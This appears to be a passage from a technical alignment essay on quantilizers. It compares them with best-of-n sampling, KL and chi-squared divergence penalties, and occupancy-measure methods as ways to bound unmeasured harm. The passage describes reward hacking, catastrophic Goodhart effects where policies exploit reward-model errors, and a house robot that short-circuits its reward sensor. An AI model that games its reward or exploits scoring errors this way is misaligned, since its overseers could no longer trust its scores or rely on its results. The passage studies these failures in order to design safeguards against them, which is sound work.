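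The optimizer would have the same protection if it had to choose from 2ⁿ strategies freshly drawn from γ. It would then be the sampled version of the quantilizer with one draw kept, so its cost factor would be at most 2ⁿ. But the post uses the list of samples only to prove that the optimizer can score well, and the optimizer is free to choose strategies outside that list.

The constant number of bits also matters more for cost than for performance. Ten extra bits of output may raise an optimizer's score only slightly, but they multiply a bound on cost by 1,024.

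A commenter on the post used a coffee-making robot to show how the q needed depends on γ. If γ consists of random motor commands, almost every draw leaves the robot twitching on the floor, so q has to be extremely small before the robot does anything useful. If γ instead consists of people steering the robot with a joystick, and they manage to make coffee about half the time, a quantilizer that keeps the top 25 percent of their attempts will do better than they do, with only 2 bits of selection. The commenter accepted that this is technically equivalent to a human imitator plus a superintelligence that can output just 2 bits. That is rather reassuring, since 2 bits give a superintelligence very little influence over what a human-like robot does.

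### What a designer needs to know to set q

The theorem holds for every q, including reckless values, so a designer can't choose q from the theorem alone. The designer also needs to know how scores are distributed under γ, how much unmeasured harm actions drawn from γ cause, and how much harm is acceptable for a given gain.

The spread of scores is the easiest of these to estimate. The designer can draw actions from γ, score them and see how much higher the top tenth or hundredth scores. The estimate gets worse as q falls, since 10,000 draws contain only about ten from the top thousandth. But a slight error mostly just makes the agent less useful.

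The harm is much harder to estimate. If none of n independent decisions was catastrophic, r is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. Ten thousand harmless decisions therefore show only that r is below 0.0003. At q = 0.001, the upper bound on the probability of catastrophe is then 30 percent. To lower it to one in a thousand by observation alone, the designer would need a record of three million harmless decisions and would need to be sure that nobody had overlooked a catastrophe among them.

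The acceptable level of harm is a value judgement, and pressure to get more out of the agent may lead operators to accept more harm. In a LessWrong discussion of a related design, one commenter worried that operators would always be tempted to let an agent optimize a little more. Each step would add little damage, and they would notice a dangerous threshold only after crossing it. With a quantilizer, each halving of q may seem modest, but it doubles the bound on expected cost, so ten halvings multiply the bound by 1,024. Another participant thought the temptation would be weaker if a theory determined q than if somebody picked it by hand. Such a theory would still need an estimate of the harm, and an operator who wants a smaller q can argue for a lower estimate.

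The trade may be less severe if the designer knows where the harm could come from. MIRI mentions a variant in Taylor's paper, "targeted-impact" quantilization, in which the designer specifies a restricted domain where the agent must have low impact and leaves it freer elsewhere. The hope is to get much of the benefit of maximizing without a proportional increase in cost. Jermyn could not see how this improves on ordinary quantilization, because the resulting rule looked the same to him.

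A simple case shows how such an improvement is possible. Suppose a trading agent can do hidden damage only through the size of its trades. It could draw a trade size at random, with the same probabilities as people's choices, and then make the highest-scoring trade of that size. Its expected hidden cost would equal the imitator's, however hard it optimized everything else about the trade. This result depends on the designer being right that only size matters. If what the agent buys can also cause harm, the agent may make the same disastrous trade every time it draws a particular size.

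## Best-of-n sampling and divergence penalties compared

Language-model developers already keep their systems near a base distribution, usually by methods other than quantilizing. One method is to sample several responses and return the one with the highest score. Another is to penalize a model during training for drifting from its starting point. We can compare these methods with the quantilizer by how much each one limits a cost that U leaves out.

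### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling is the sampled version of the quantilizer with one draw kept, so its cost factor is at most n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probabilities for the case where no two actions tie. Let F(a) be the probability that a draw from γ scores at most U(a), and let F⁻(a) be the probability that it scores strictly less. Then

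P(a) = F(a)ⁿ − F⁻(a)ⁿ

The first term is the probability that no draw beats a, and the second removes the cases where every draw falls short of it.

With the five actions from the earlier tables, best-of-10 chooses Z, Y, X, W and V with probabilities of 0.096, 0.306, 0.491, 0.106 and 0.001. Its expected utility is 5.27, compared with 5.8 for the 0.1-quantilizer. Both have a cost factor of at most 10.

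When U is uniform between 0 and 1, an action with score u has a probability ratio of n × uⁿ⁻¹ under best-of-n. For n = 10, the ratio is 10 at a score of 1 but only 3.9 at 0.9, while the quantilizer keeps it at 10 across the whole top tenth. Best-of-10 misses the top tenth 35 percent of the time, when all ten draws fall below it. Its mean utility is 10/11, or 0.909, compared with 0.95 for the quantilizer. Best-of-n needs 19 draws to average 0.95, which raises its cost ceiling to 19.

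For other distributions of U, the same figures describe the win rate, which is the probability of outscoring a fresh draw from γ, counting a tie as half a win. Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n has a win rate of at most n/(n + 1).

If scores follow a normal distribution, the gap in utility between best-of-n sampling and a quantilizer with the same cost ceiling narrows as n grows. The best of 10, 100 and 1,000 draws average 1.54, 2.51 and 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.755, 2.665 and 3.367 for the matching quantilizers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives a general limit of √(2 ln n) standard deviations, which grows very slowly, while the cost ceiling grows in proportion to n.

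A designer can recover most of the difference by drawing more samples and picking at random from several of the best. In the uniform case, picking from the best 10 of 100 draws gives a mean utility of 0.946, again with a ceiling of 10, but requires ten times as many draws.

### KL divergence and exponential weighting

Another approach is to measure how far a policy is from γ and limit that distance. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

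D_KL(P‖γ) = Σ P(a) × ln(P(a)/γ(a))

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the probability ratio over the actions that the policy takes, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The logarithm of the cost factor depends only on the largest ratio. When U is uniform, every action that the 0.1-quantilizer takes has a ratio of 10, so both quantities equal ln 10, or about 2.30 nats.

KL divergence is standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where developers first train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer and then train a language model to earn high reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe the KL penalty as mainly a way to limit the effect of errors in the reward model, by keeping the language model near the responses on which developers trained it. In the notation used here, the training objective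 is

E_P[U] − (1/β) × D_KL(P‖γ)

where a larger β means a weaker penalty. The policy with the highest value is

P_β(a) = γ(a) × exp(βU(a))/Z

where Z = E_γ[exp(βU)] makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why it is best, take logarithms of this formula, solve for U(a) and substitute the result into the objective. For any policy P, the objective then equals

(1/β) × ln Z − (1/β) × D_KL(P‖P_β)

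The first term doesn't depend on P. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions, so the objective is highest when P is P_β. So no policy has a higher expected utility than P_β unless its KL divergence from γ is also larger.

The next table compares the policies when U is uniform between 0 and 1.

| Policy | Cost factor | KL divergence (nats) | Mean utility |
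|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 1.40 | 0.909 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 10 | 2.30 | 0.950 |
| Exponential weighting, β = 10 | 10 | 1.30 | 0.900 |
| Exponential weighting, β = 27.2 | 27.2 | 2.30 | 0.963 |

If the designer limits the cost factor to 10, the quantilizer is best and exponential weighting is worst. If the designer limits KL divergence to 2.30 nats, exponential weighting is best, but its cost factor is about 27. The choice between the two policies therefore depends on which constraint protects against the harm the designer is worried about.

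Best-of-10 comes close to the highest mean utility possible for its KL divergence. Its mean utility is 0.9091, compared with 0.9095 for an exponentially weighted policy with the same divergence. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports that best-of-n also closely matches the theoretical tradeoff between reward and KL divergence in language models. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces Best-of-Poisson, a variant that comes even closer to the exponentially weighted policy when rewards are uniform.

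The 1.40 nats for best-of-10 comes from the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami and colleagues show that this formula is an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n, though many papers had treated it as exact. For example, if γ is uniform over two actions, the KL divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

Exponential weighting also depends on the size of a score, not just its rank. For the five actions, a β of about 0.318 gives a cost factor of 10 and an expected utility of 3.73. If an error doubles Z's score from 10 to 20, the exponentially weighted agent takes Z with probability 0.73 instead of 0.10, and its cost factor rises to 73. The 0.1-quantilizer and best-of-10 take Z as often as before, because Z already ranked highest.

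If U lies between 0 and 1, no ratio under P_β exceeds exp(β). A designer who caps the score this way and actually obtains P_β therefore has a bound on expected cost for every non-negative cost function, though the bound may be weak. A limit on KL divergence alone gives no such bound.

### What a small KL divergence allows

Suppose a catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion under γ. A policy raises this to one in a hundred and otherwise behaves exactly like γ. Its KL divergence is

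0.01 × ln(0.01/0.000000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999999999) = 0.161 − 0.010 = 0.151

This is about 0.15 nats, a small fraction of the 0.1-quantilizer's 2.30. But if all the unmeasured cost comes from the catastrophe, the policy's expected cost is ten million times that of γ, while the quantilizer's is at most 10 times that of γ.

KL divergence gives only a small penalty to a policy that makes a rare event far more likely, as long as the event remains fairly uncommon. If a policy makes a catastrophe ten million times more likely, raising its probability to 0.01, the logarithm turns that ratio into about 16, and weighting by the probability of 0.01 reduces the contribution to about 0.16.

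We can still derive a limit on expected cost from KL divergence if we know more about c. The argument that P_β is optimal works for any function of the action. If we replace βU with θc, where θ is any positive number, it gives

E_P[c] ≤ (1/θ) × (D_KL(P‖γ) + ln E_γ[exp(θc)])

The designer now needs a limit on the average of exp(θc), not just on the average of c. If very large costs are too common under γ, the average of exp(θc) is infinite for every θ and the inequality gives no finite bound.

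Kwa and colleagues study this problem for rewards. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. They first prove that if some quantity has a heavy-tailed distribution under γ, a policy can make its mean arbitrarily high while keeping KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

For example, let the probability of exceeding x be 1/x² for any x of at least 1, so that the mean is 2. A policy raises the probability of exceeding 1,000 from one in a million to one in a hundred, without changing the relative frequencies above 1,000. Values above 1,000 average 2,000, so this adds about 20 to the mean, and the KL divergence is 0.08 nats. If the policy instead raises the probability of exceeding a million from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁵, it again adds about 20, but the KL divergence is only 0.00015 nats. The KL divergence needed for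 the same gain keeps falling as the policy moves further into the tail.

If the heavy-tailed quantity is the score U, and the heavy tail comes from errors, some policies have an enormous expected score and almost no KL divergence, but their true utility is no better than that of γ. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the quantity is the unknown cost c, the same theorem means that a policy with a small KL divergence can have any expected cost. When the distribution is light-tailed, a limit on KL divergence also limits the mean.

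These theorems show that bad policies exist within the limit, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed penalty would more likely raise the score and the KL divergence together. They consider catastrophic Goodhart more likely if developers cap the KL divergence or adjust the penalty to keep the divergence near a target.

They also analyse an agent that chooses at random from everything scoring above a threshold, which is a quantilizer whose q is the probability of exceeding the threshold. If U is the sum of true utility and an independent error with a sufficiently heavier tail, the agent's expected true utility falls back to the average under γ as the threshold rises and q approaches zero. Very strong quantilizing is then no better than imitation, even though the agent's score keeps rising. If the independent error has a light enough tail, expected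 true utility instead rises without limit, provided true utility has no maximum.

The error's independence from true utility matters. In one of their counterexamples, true utility is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is exact when true utility is more than 1 away from 0, but has a normally distributed error with standard deviation 2 when it is closer. All the tails are light, and the errors average zero at every level of true utility. But extremely high scores come almost entirely from actions with large errors and a true utility between −1 and 1. The expected true utility of the agent's actions therefore stays below 1 however strictly it selects, even though true utility has no maximum.

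To find out whether real reward models have heavy tails, the team tested two, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama model. Most of the distributions looked approximately normal, but Starling's scores for random sequences were ambiguous.

They also searched for sequences that Starling would rate very highly. A policy that produced the highest-rated sequence from this search 1 percent of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, but its KL divergence from the Llama model would be 13.35 nats because Llama is so unlikely to produce that sequence. This is reassuring about Starling, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. A light-tailed reward is also only indirect evidence about the tail of the error, and it is no evidence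 about harms that the reward model doesn't score.

### Adding a bonus for likely actions

A designer might try to get the effect of a KL penalty by giving the agent a bonus for actions that are common under γ. The agent then takes the action with the highest value of

U(a) + w × ln γ(a)

where w is the weight on imitation. Carey points out that an agent of this kind still settles on one action, so it has no bound on its expected cost when the actions form a continuum.

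The KL penalty behaves differently because it contains another term. With w in place of 1/β, the penalized objective is

E_P[U] − w × D_KL(P‖γ) = E_P[U + w × ln γ] + w × H(P)

where H(P) = −Σ P(a) × ln P(a) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. The entropy term makes it worthwhile to take several actions with different probabilities. Without it, the objective is just an average of fixed values, one per action, and the way to maximize an average is to put all the probability on the highest value.

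For the five actions and w = 2, the values are 0.79 for Z, 0.56 for Y, 0.21 for X, −0.41 for W and −0.39 for V. The agent always takes Z, as a maximizer would, and has a cost factor of 100. With the entropy term and the same w, it would take Z 27 percent of the time. Raising w to 3 without the entropy term makes the agent always take V, which lowers the cost factor to 2, but only because V is so common under γ. If the actions were detailed plans, each very improbable under γ, no value of w would bring the cost factor down.

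As of 2019, Carey knew of no published algorithm for combining reinforcement learning with imitation that wasn't a variation on a weighted sum. He notes that the existing algorithms were not designed to handle errors in the reward. A network trained this way may still act somewhat randomly, but its objective does not reward keeping the ratios low.

### The chi-squared bound

Chi-squared divergence is stricter than KL divergence about large ratios. It is the average squared difference between the probability ratio and 1:

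χ²(P‖γ) = E_γ[(P(a)/γ(a) − 1)²]

Chi-squared divergence equals the policy's average probability ratio minus 1. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, so a ratio of ten million counts as about 16 in KL divergence but as ten million in chi-squared divergence. The policy that raised the probability of a catastrophe from one in a billion to one in a hundred has a KL divergence of 0.15 but a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000.

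To turn this into a bound on expected cost, start with the difference between the policy's expected cost and that of γ. We can write it as

E_P[c] − E_γ[c] = E_γ[(P(a)/γ(a) − 1) × (c(a) − E_γ[c])]

Subtracting E_γ[c] inside the second bracket changes nothing, because the first bracket averages zero under γ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares. The average square of the first bracket is χ², and that of the second is the variance of c under γ. Therefore

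E_P[c] ≤ E_γ[c] + √(χ²(P‖γ) × Var_γ(c))

To use the chi-squared bound, the designer needs to know the variance of the unknown cost as well as its average. The bound is good when the cost varies little. For example, a 0.1-quantilizer has a chi-squared divergence of at most 9. If c averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the bound is 1 + √9 × 0.1 = 1.3, whereas the limit on ratios gives a bound of 10.

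The bound is far worse for rare disasters. A harm of a million units with a probability of one in a million also has an average of 1, but its standard deviation is about 1,000, so the bound is about 3,001. The designer is also unlikely to know this standard deviation, because a record of ordinary decisions will seldom include the disaster.

For each of the three measures, the next table shows the highest probability of catastrophe a policy can reach while staying within the 0.1-quantilizer's limit on that measure.

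| Probability under γ | KL at most 2.30 | Chi-squared at most 9 | Cost factor at most 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.096 | 0.01 |
| 1 in a million | 0.20 | 0.003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.13 | 0.000095 | 0.00000001 |

Making the catastrophe a million times rarer under γ lowers the KL limit only from 43 percent to 13 percent. It lowers the chi-squared limit by a factor of about 1,000 and the limit from the cost factor by a factor of a million.

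The policy with the highest expected utility for a given chi-squared divergence has a probability ratio that is zero below a threshold score and rises linearly above it. With uniform scores and a chi-squared divergence of 9, the threshold is 0.867. The mean utility is 0.956, slightly more than the 0.1-quantilizer's, and the cost factor is 15.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, apply chi-squared divergence to reward hacking, which they define as getting less true reward than the base policy by optimizing a proxy that correlates with true reward under that policy. Let r be the correlation, and measure each reward in its own standard deviations under γ. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error with a standard deviation of 1. Changing the policy can raise the average error by at most √χ², so

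gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

A 0.1-quantilizer with normally distributed proxy scores raises the average proxy score by 1.755 standard deviations. If the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward is 0.9, the inequality guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 0.50 standard deviations. If r is 0.8, the lower bound is −0.06, so even a fairly strong correlation doesn't guarantee an improvement. At q = 0.01 with r = 0.9, the bound falls to −1.86. The inequality suggests penalizing the square root of χ², with a coefficient of √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation. The coefficient is larger when the correlation is weaker, which keeps the policy closer to the base policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this result.

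For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues compare occupancy measures, the distributions of the situations an agent encounters and the actions it takes over time. They do this because small changes in individual actions can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step than the base policy had action probabilities similar to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range.

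They tested the penalties in a traffic simulator, a pandemic simulator, the diabetes simulator, a small grid world and a language-model task. Optimizing the proxy without a penalty led to reward hacking in all five. In the diabetes task, the true reward (in thousands) was −72.6 for the base policy and −599.0 for the unpenalized agent. Penalizing divergence in the occupancy of states and actions raised it to −47.6 with chi-squared and −48.9 with KL, but penalizing divergence in action probabilities did not improve on the base policy with either. In the language-model task, where a larger reward model stood in for the true reward, chi-squared reached 16.94 and KL 16.81, against 16.37 for the base policy.

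Chi-squared usually did as well as KL or better, but KL had the best result in the pandemic task. The differences were often small, and in the multi-step tasks the choice of divergence mattered less than whether the penalty covered the situations the agent reached. Each figure is the median of five runs at the method's best penalty strength.

### Coverage and language-model alignment

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) study how well a system can choose among a model's responses when its reward model is imperfect. They assume that true reward lies between 0 and a known maximum, and that the reward model has a mean squared error of ε² on responses drawn from γ. They measure success by regret, the amount by which the system's true reward falls short of that of some better policy P*.

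The smallest achievable regret depends on how well γ covers the responses that P* would give. Huang and colleagues measure this coverage by C, the average probability ratio of P*, which is 1 plus its chi-squared divergence. They prove that every selection method has a worst-case regret of at least ¼ × √(C × ε²). More computation can't remove this limit, because the system can't get the information it would need from a reward model with these errors.

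Best-of-n can incur regret because too few draws may include nothing as good as P* would produce, or because too many draws let the system find responses that the reward model overrates. The regret from overrated responses grows in proportion to √(n × ε²). Because squared error is never negative, the limit on probability ratios means that best-of-n multiplies its average, ε², by at most n, and the average error is at most the square root of the result. With ε = 0.01, the average error is at most 0.1 for 100 draws and at most 1 for 10,000 draws, which is the whole scale if rewards run from 0 to 1.

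Huang and colleagues prove that this growth can happen. Even with the best choice of n, best-of-n can have regret proportional to ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves regret proportional to ε. If we ignore the other factors, an ε of 0.001 gives a regret of 0.01 for best-of-n and 0.001 for the best possible method.

Best-of-n does better if P* has a low cost factor, a condition called uniform coverage. It then needs somewhat more draws than the cost factor of P*, and its regret is again roughly proportional to ε. Tasks with right and wrong answers are a favourable case. If a fraction s of responses is correct, restricting γ to those responses gives each a ratio of 1/s, so the average and largest ratios are equal. The restricted policy is a quantilizer with q = s.

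InferenceTimePessimism draws approximately from the policy whose probability ratio to the base policy rises linearly with reward above a threshold. Its guarantee has the best possible dependence on ε and C, and doesn't weaken as more samples are drawn. Sampling is practical because the ratios are at most about R/w, where R is the maximum reward and w is the weight on the chi-squared penalty. Rejection sampling to imitate the exponentially weighted policy can take around exp(R/w) draws. If R/w is 20, that is nearly 500 million draws, while InferenceTimePessimism needs a modest multiple of 20.

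In experiments with the language model Phi-3-Mini and up to 8,192 draws per question, InferenceTimePessimism's advantage over best-of-n depended on the reward model. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, best-of-n with a weak reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6 percent relative to the base model, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9 percent. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1 percent and InferenceTimePessimism by 12.4 percent. Many of the differences were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues suspect this was because the answers were either right or wrong, the case in which their theory predicts that best-of-n will do nearly as well as possible.

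Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, question whether expected reward is the right measure of success. Developers usually train reward models on comparisons between responses, so the numerical values may mean little. They prove that best-of-n with a suitable n is optimal if success means a high win rate and the reward model gets most comparisons right under γ. They also propose a new variant of best-of-n and prove that the chi-squared method's regret in win rate can be arbitrarily worse than the variant's.

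Win rate is a natural measure of quality for chat responses, but it gives no protection against rare disasters, because a response that is slightly worse than the alternative and one that causes a catastrophe each count as one loss. The results of Huang and colleagues have a similar limitation, since they assume a bounded scale on which no response can score below zero.

The variant proposed by Sriraman and Block uses a penalty that is closely related to the quantilizer's limit on ratios. For a chosen number M, the E_M-divergence adds up the probability that a policy assigns to actions beyond M times their base probability:

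E_M(P‖γ) = Σ max(P(a) − M × γ(a), 0)

It is zero exactly when the cost factor is at most M, so it is zero for a q-quantilizer with M = 1/q. A policy with a small positive value exceeds the limit only slightly. If no action can cost more than L, the excess adds at most L times this amount:

E_P[c] ≤ M × E_γ[c] + L × E_M(P‖γ)

Suppose M is 10 and the excess probability is one in a million. The excess adds at most 0.001 to the expected cost if the worst possible cost is 1,000 units, but it can add a million if the worst possible cost is a trillion. With no limit on cost, the designer has a guarantee only if the excess is exactly zero.

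## Assumptions of the bound and what happens without them

The limit on probability ratios protects a designer who has no idea how bad the worst action could be, but it depends on four assumptions: U never leaves out a benefit, actions drawn from γ do little unmeasured harm, the agent samples from γ itself, not a faulty copy, and all the cost comes from one decision. If any of these is false, the agent's expected cost may far exceed 1/q times that of ordinary behaviour, or the bound may hold but be too high to be useful.

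### Omitted benefits and butterfly effects

The proof multiplies both sides of P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q by c(a), so c(a) can't be negative. A negative cost is a benefit that the score misses. For example, a routine check may prevent accidents that nobody would have traced to its absence. Benefits like this can hide harm by offsetting it in the average cost.

Suppose Z, one of the five actions from the earlier tables, does 100 units of unmeasured harm, and V, another, does 2 units of unmeasured good. An imitator takes Z one time in a hundred and V half the time, so the harm and the good both average 1 and cancel. A designer who looks only at overall results sees nothing wrong with ordinary behaviour. But the 0.1-quantilizer takes Z ten times as often and never takes V, so its net cost is 10, compared with 0 for the base distribution.

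Taylor raised a large-scale version of this problem in 2015. Through butterfly effects, a trivial action can have enormous consequences, so most ordinary actions may turn out either very good or very bad, though no human could tell which. The good and the bad would roughly cancel under γ, but a quantilizer might keep most of the harm and lose the benefit. Taylor pointed out that a superintelligent system could perhaps predict which actions would turn out well and which badly.

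Suppose half of all ordinary actions lead to a gain of 1,000 and half to a loss of 1,000. If the ranking by U is unrelated to these effects, the top tenth of γ contains both kinds equally and the average effect stays at zero. If high-scoring actions tend to be harmful, the top tenth may contain only harmful actions, in which case the agent's expected loss is 1,000.

The designer can make the cost non-negative again by counting harms and ignoring benefits, as Taylor does in the comparison with doing nothing. Half the actions then have a cost of 1,000 and the rest have a cost of 0. The bound holds, but the expected cost under γ is 500, so the bound at q = 0.1 is 5,000, which is higher than the cost of any action. Taylor left open how serious the problem is in practice and how to reduce it.

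### How the best policy depends on what U can omit

Carey works out which policy has the best guarantee under different limits on what U can omit. In each case, the designer assumes only that the net omitted cost averages at most k under γ, so omitted benefits can offset omitted harms.

Suppose U can miss a benefit of at most b on any action. If we add b to every action's cost, the result is never negative and averages at most k + b under γ. The usual bound then applies, and subtracting b again gives

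E_P[c] ≤ k/q + b × (1 − q)/q

In the example with Z and V, k is 0 and b is 2, so the bound at q = 0.1 is 18. Quantilizing is still the best policy, but the agent should choose q as if its cost budget were k + b. For the five actions with k = 0.18, a b of only 0.4 lowers the best guaranteed value from 4 to 2.4, and the best q is now between 0.2 and 0.5. Merely allowing actions to be better than their scores worsens the guarantee, because benefits on common actions leave room for more harm on rare ones at the same average cost.

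If omitted harms and benefits are both unlimited, only imitating γ guarantees a lower bound on expected true utility. The harm of 100 on Z and the benefit of 2 on V cancel under γ but lower the 0.1-quantilizer's expected true utility by 10. If both are multiplied by a million, they still cancel under γ, but the quantilizer loses 10 million. An adversary can make the loss arbitrarily large for any policy that differs from γ, because such a policy must take some action more often than γ does and another less often. Even a quantilizer that discards only the lowest-scoring 1 percent of γ has no guarantee. The imitator takes every action exactly as often as γ does, so its expected true utility is at least E_γ[U] − k.

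Now suppose that no action can do more than C units of omitted harm, but omitted benefits have no limit. The 0.1-quantilizer never takes V, so the adversary can give V an enormous benefit to offset harm of C on every action the quantilizer does take. The quantilizer's guaranteed value is then 5.8 − C, while a maximizer's is 10 − C, so the quantilizer gives up utility without gaining any protection. With k = 0.18 and C = 20, the guaranteed values are −14.2 for the quantilizer, −10 for the maximizer and 1.9 for the imitator.

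As printed, Carey's theorem for this case puts every policy's guarantee at or below both the imitator's and the maximizer's. That can't be right, because the imitator and the maximizer are themselves policies, and the better one's guarantee is above the other's. The proof shows that a policy's guarantee is at most a weighted average of these two guarantees. A weighted average can exceed the smaller value but not the larger, so the proof establishes that no policy has a higher guarantee than the better of the two.

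If U omits no benefits and no action can do more than C units of harm, the best guarantee follows from the earlier game against an adversary. There, the adversary can hold every action's true utility down to the threshold t but no lower. Now the cost on the highest-scoring action must also be at most C, so the adversary can't push that action's true utility below max U − C. A quantilizer guarantees t, and a maximizer guarantees max U − C. Therefore

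best guaranteed value = the larger of t and max U − C

For the five actions with k = 0.18, t is 4 and the highest score is 10. Maximizing is at least as good as quantilizing if no action can do more than 6 units of omitted harm.

The next table collects the results for k = 0.18.

| What U may omit from one action | Best policy | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| Any harm, no benefit | Quantilize | 4 |
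| Any harm, benefit up to 0.4 | Quantilize with a larger q | 2.4 |
| Harm up to 20, no benefit | Quantilize | 4 |
| Harm up to 20, any benefit | Imitate | 1.9 |
| Any harm, any benefit | Imitate | 1.9 |
| Harm up to 5, with or without benefits | Maximize | 5 |

Carey thought the row with no limits was the right model for a fully general, autonomous agent, because its actions could affect the distant future for better or worse. He thought Taylor's original assumption might be reasonable for narrower tasks if doing modestly better than a person is enough, people express everything important either in the score or in their own behaviour, and the agent doesn't make enormous unseen benefits rarer. He considered it an open question whether any important task meets these conditions.

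Only one of Carey's three tasks, pinball, meets the condition for a guarantee. The cost its proxy omits, a penalty for the time the ball spends trapped between the bumpers, is never negative. In Mountain Car and Hopper, Carey treats the gap between proxy and true reward as unlimited in both directions, so only the imitator has a guarantee. Yet Hopper was the only task in which a quantilizer clearly beat the imitator.

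The quantilizer may have done well on Hopper because leaning forward correlated with good performance in people's recorded attempts, so imitating the attempts with the most lean meant imitating better runs. The maximizer leaned until it fell over. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks is true of the maximizers but not of the imitators. The imitating networks for Mountain Car and Hopper were small, with two layers of 20 units each.

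### When ordinary behaviour is costly

The bound multiplies whatever harm γ does. Stuart Armstrong sketched several ways this can make a quantilizer fail. In the hopeful case, most high-scoring actions are fairly harmless and only the few with extreme scores are dangerous. The agent then takes too many mediocre actions if q is too large, and only dangerous ones if q is too small. If every high-scoring action is harmful, no value of q helps, which Armstrong attributed to the designer having chosen a terrible score.

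For example, suppose each action in the top 1 percent of γ costs 50 and all others cost nothing. The base cost is 0.5. A 0.1-quantilizer takes a costly action one time in ten, for an expected cost of 5, while a 0.01-quantilizer always takes one, for a cost of 50. If every action in the top tenth costs 50, the base cost is 5 and the 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is also 50. None of these figures exceeds the bound. The designer's mistake would be to underestimate k or to pick a q too small for it.

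The harm done by an action may also depend on who takes it. If a human trader enters an absurdly large order, a colleague will usually query it. If nobody checks the agent's orders, the same order does more damage, and an estimate of k based on records of human trading will be too low.

Armstrong considered a different rule, in which the agent chooses among all actions whose scores are within some percentage of the best. This avoids mediocre actions but makes it more likely that every candidate is dangerous. It also doesn't limit the cost factor. Among the five actions, only Z scores within 10 percent of the best, so the agent would always take Z and have a cost factor of 100.

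He also suggested changing the situation so that safe, successful actions are common. Suppose the agent's task is to make one paperclip, and its utility can't rise once it has made one. The designer leaves it some steel, basic machinery for melting and stretching it, and a pair of manipulator arms. People can see that there is a safe way to make a paperclip with this equipment, and if there is one, there are probably many similar ones. If a person with the same equipment would succeed half the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 can succeed every time, and its expected cost is at most double the person's. The method depends on people judging correctly that a safe plan exists. Armstrong acknowledged that they could be wrong, but thought the judgement reasonable for a paperclip. The judgement is harder to make for a task that nobody knows how to do.

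### Errors in a learned base distribution

Developers rarely have γ itself. They usually have a model trained to imitate people, and the agent samples from the model's distribution, which we can call γ̂. If the model never gives an action more than r times its true probability, then

P(a) ≤ γ̂(a)/q ≤ (r/q) × γ(a)

and the cost factor is at most r/q. For example, suppose the model gives Z a probability of 0.03 instead of 0.01 and takes the difference from V. The 0.1-quantilizer then takes Z with probability 0.3, which is 30 times as often as people do.

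The error can be much larger for rare actions. If people take some catastrophic action once in a billion decisions and the model gives it a probability of one in a million, r is 1,000. A 0.01-quantilizer might then take the action once in ten thousand decisions instead of at most once in ten million. Comparing the model with a million recorded human decisions would probably not reveal the error, because the action would almost certainly not appear among them.

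Small errors also compound when the action is a long plan. If a model writes a plan in 1,000 steps and overestimates the probability of each step by 1 percent, it overestimates the probability of the whole plan by a factor of about 21,000. So a model can be nearly accurate at every step and still be a poor base distribution for whole plans.

If the worst possible cost is C, the designer can use a limit on the total error instead. Let ε be the total variation distance between γ and γ̂, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of actions. The expected cost under γ̂ is at most k + εC, so

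E_P[c] ≤ k/q + εC/q

With k = 1, q = 0.01, C = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, k/q and εC/q are both 100, so the error doubles the bound. If C is a million, the same ε adds 100,000 to the bound. To keep the added term no larger than the original bound, ε has to be at most k/C, which is very small if the worst case is a catastrophe. If cost has no upper limit and the model gives some probability to an action that people never take, there is no bound on the expected cost.

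One way to avoid the problem is to have n real people each propose a plan, then have the agent score the proposals and pick at random from the best m. Each proposal is a true draw from γ, so the bound for the sampled version holds with a factor of n/m, without a model of γ. But at q = 0.01 every decision takes the work of 100 people, and the agent can only choose plans that somebody has proposed.

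### Uniform base distributions

A designer with no record of human behaviour might give every option the same probability. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies a version of this for an agent that moves between states and observes a reward from 0 to 1 in each. In corrupt states, the observed reward differs from the true reward. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

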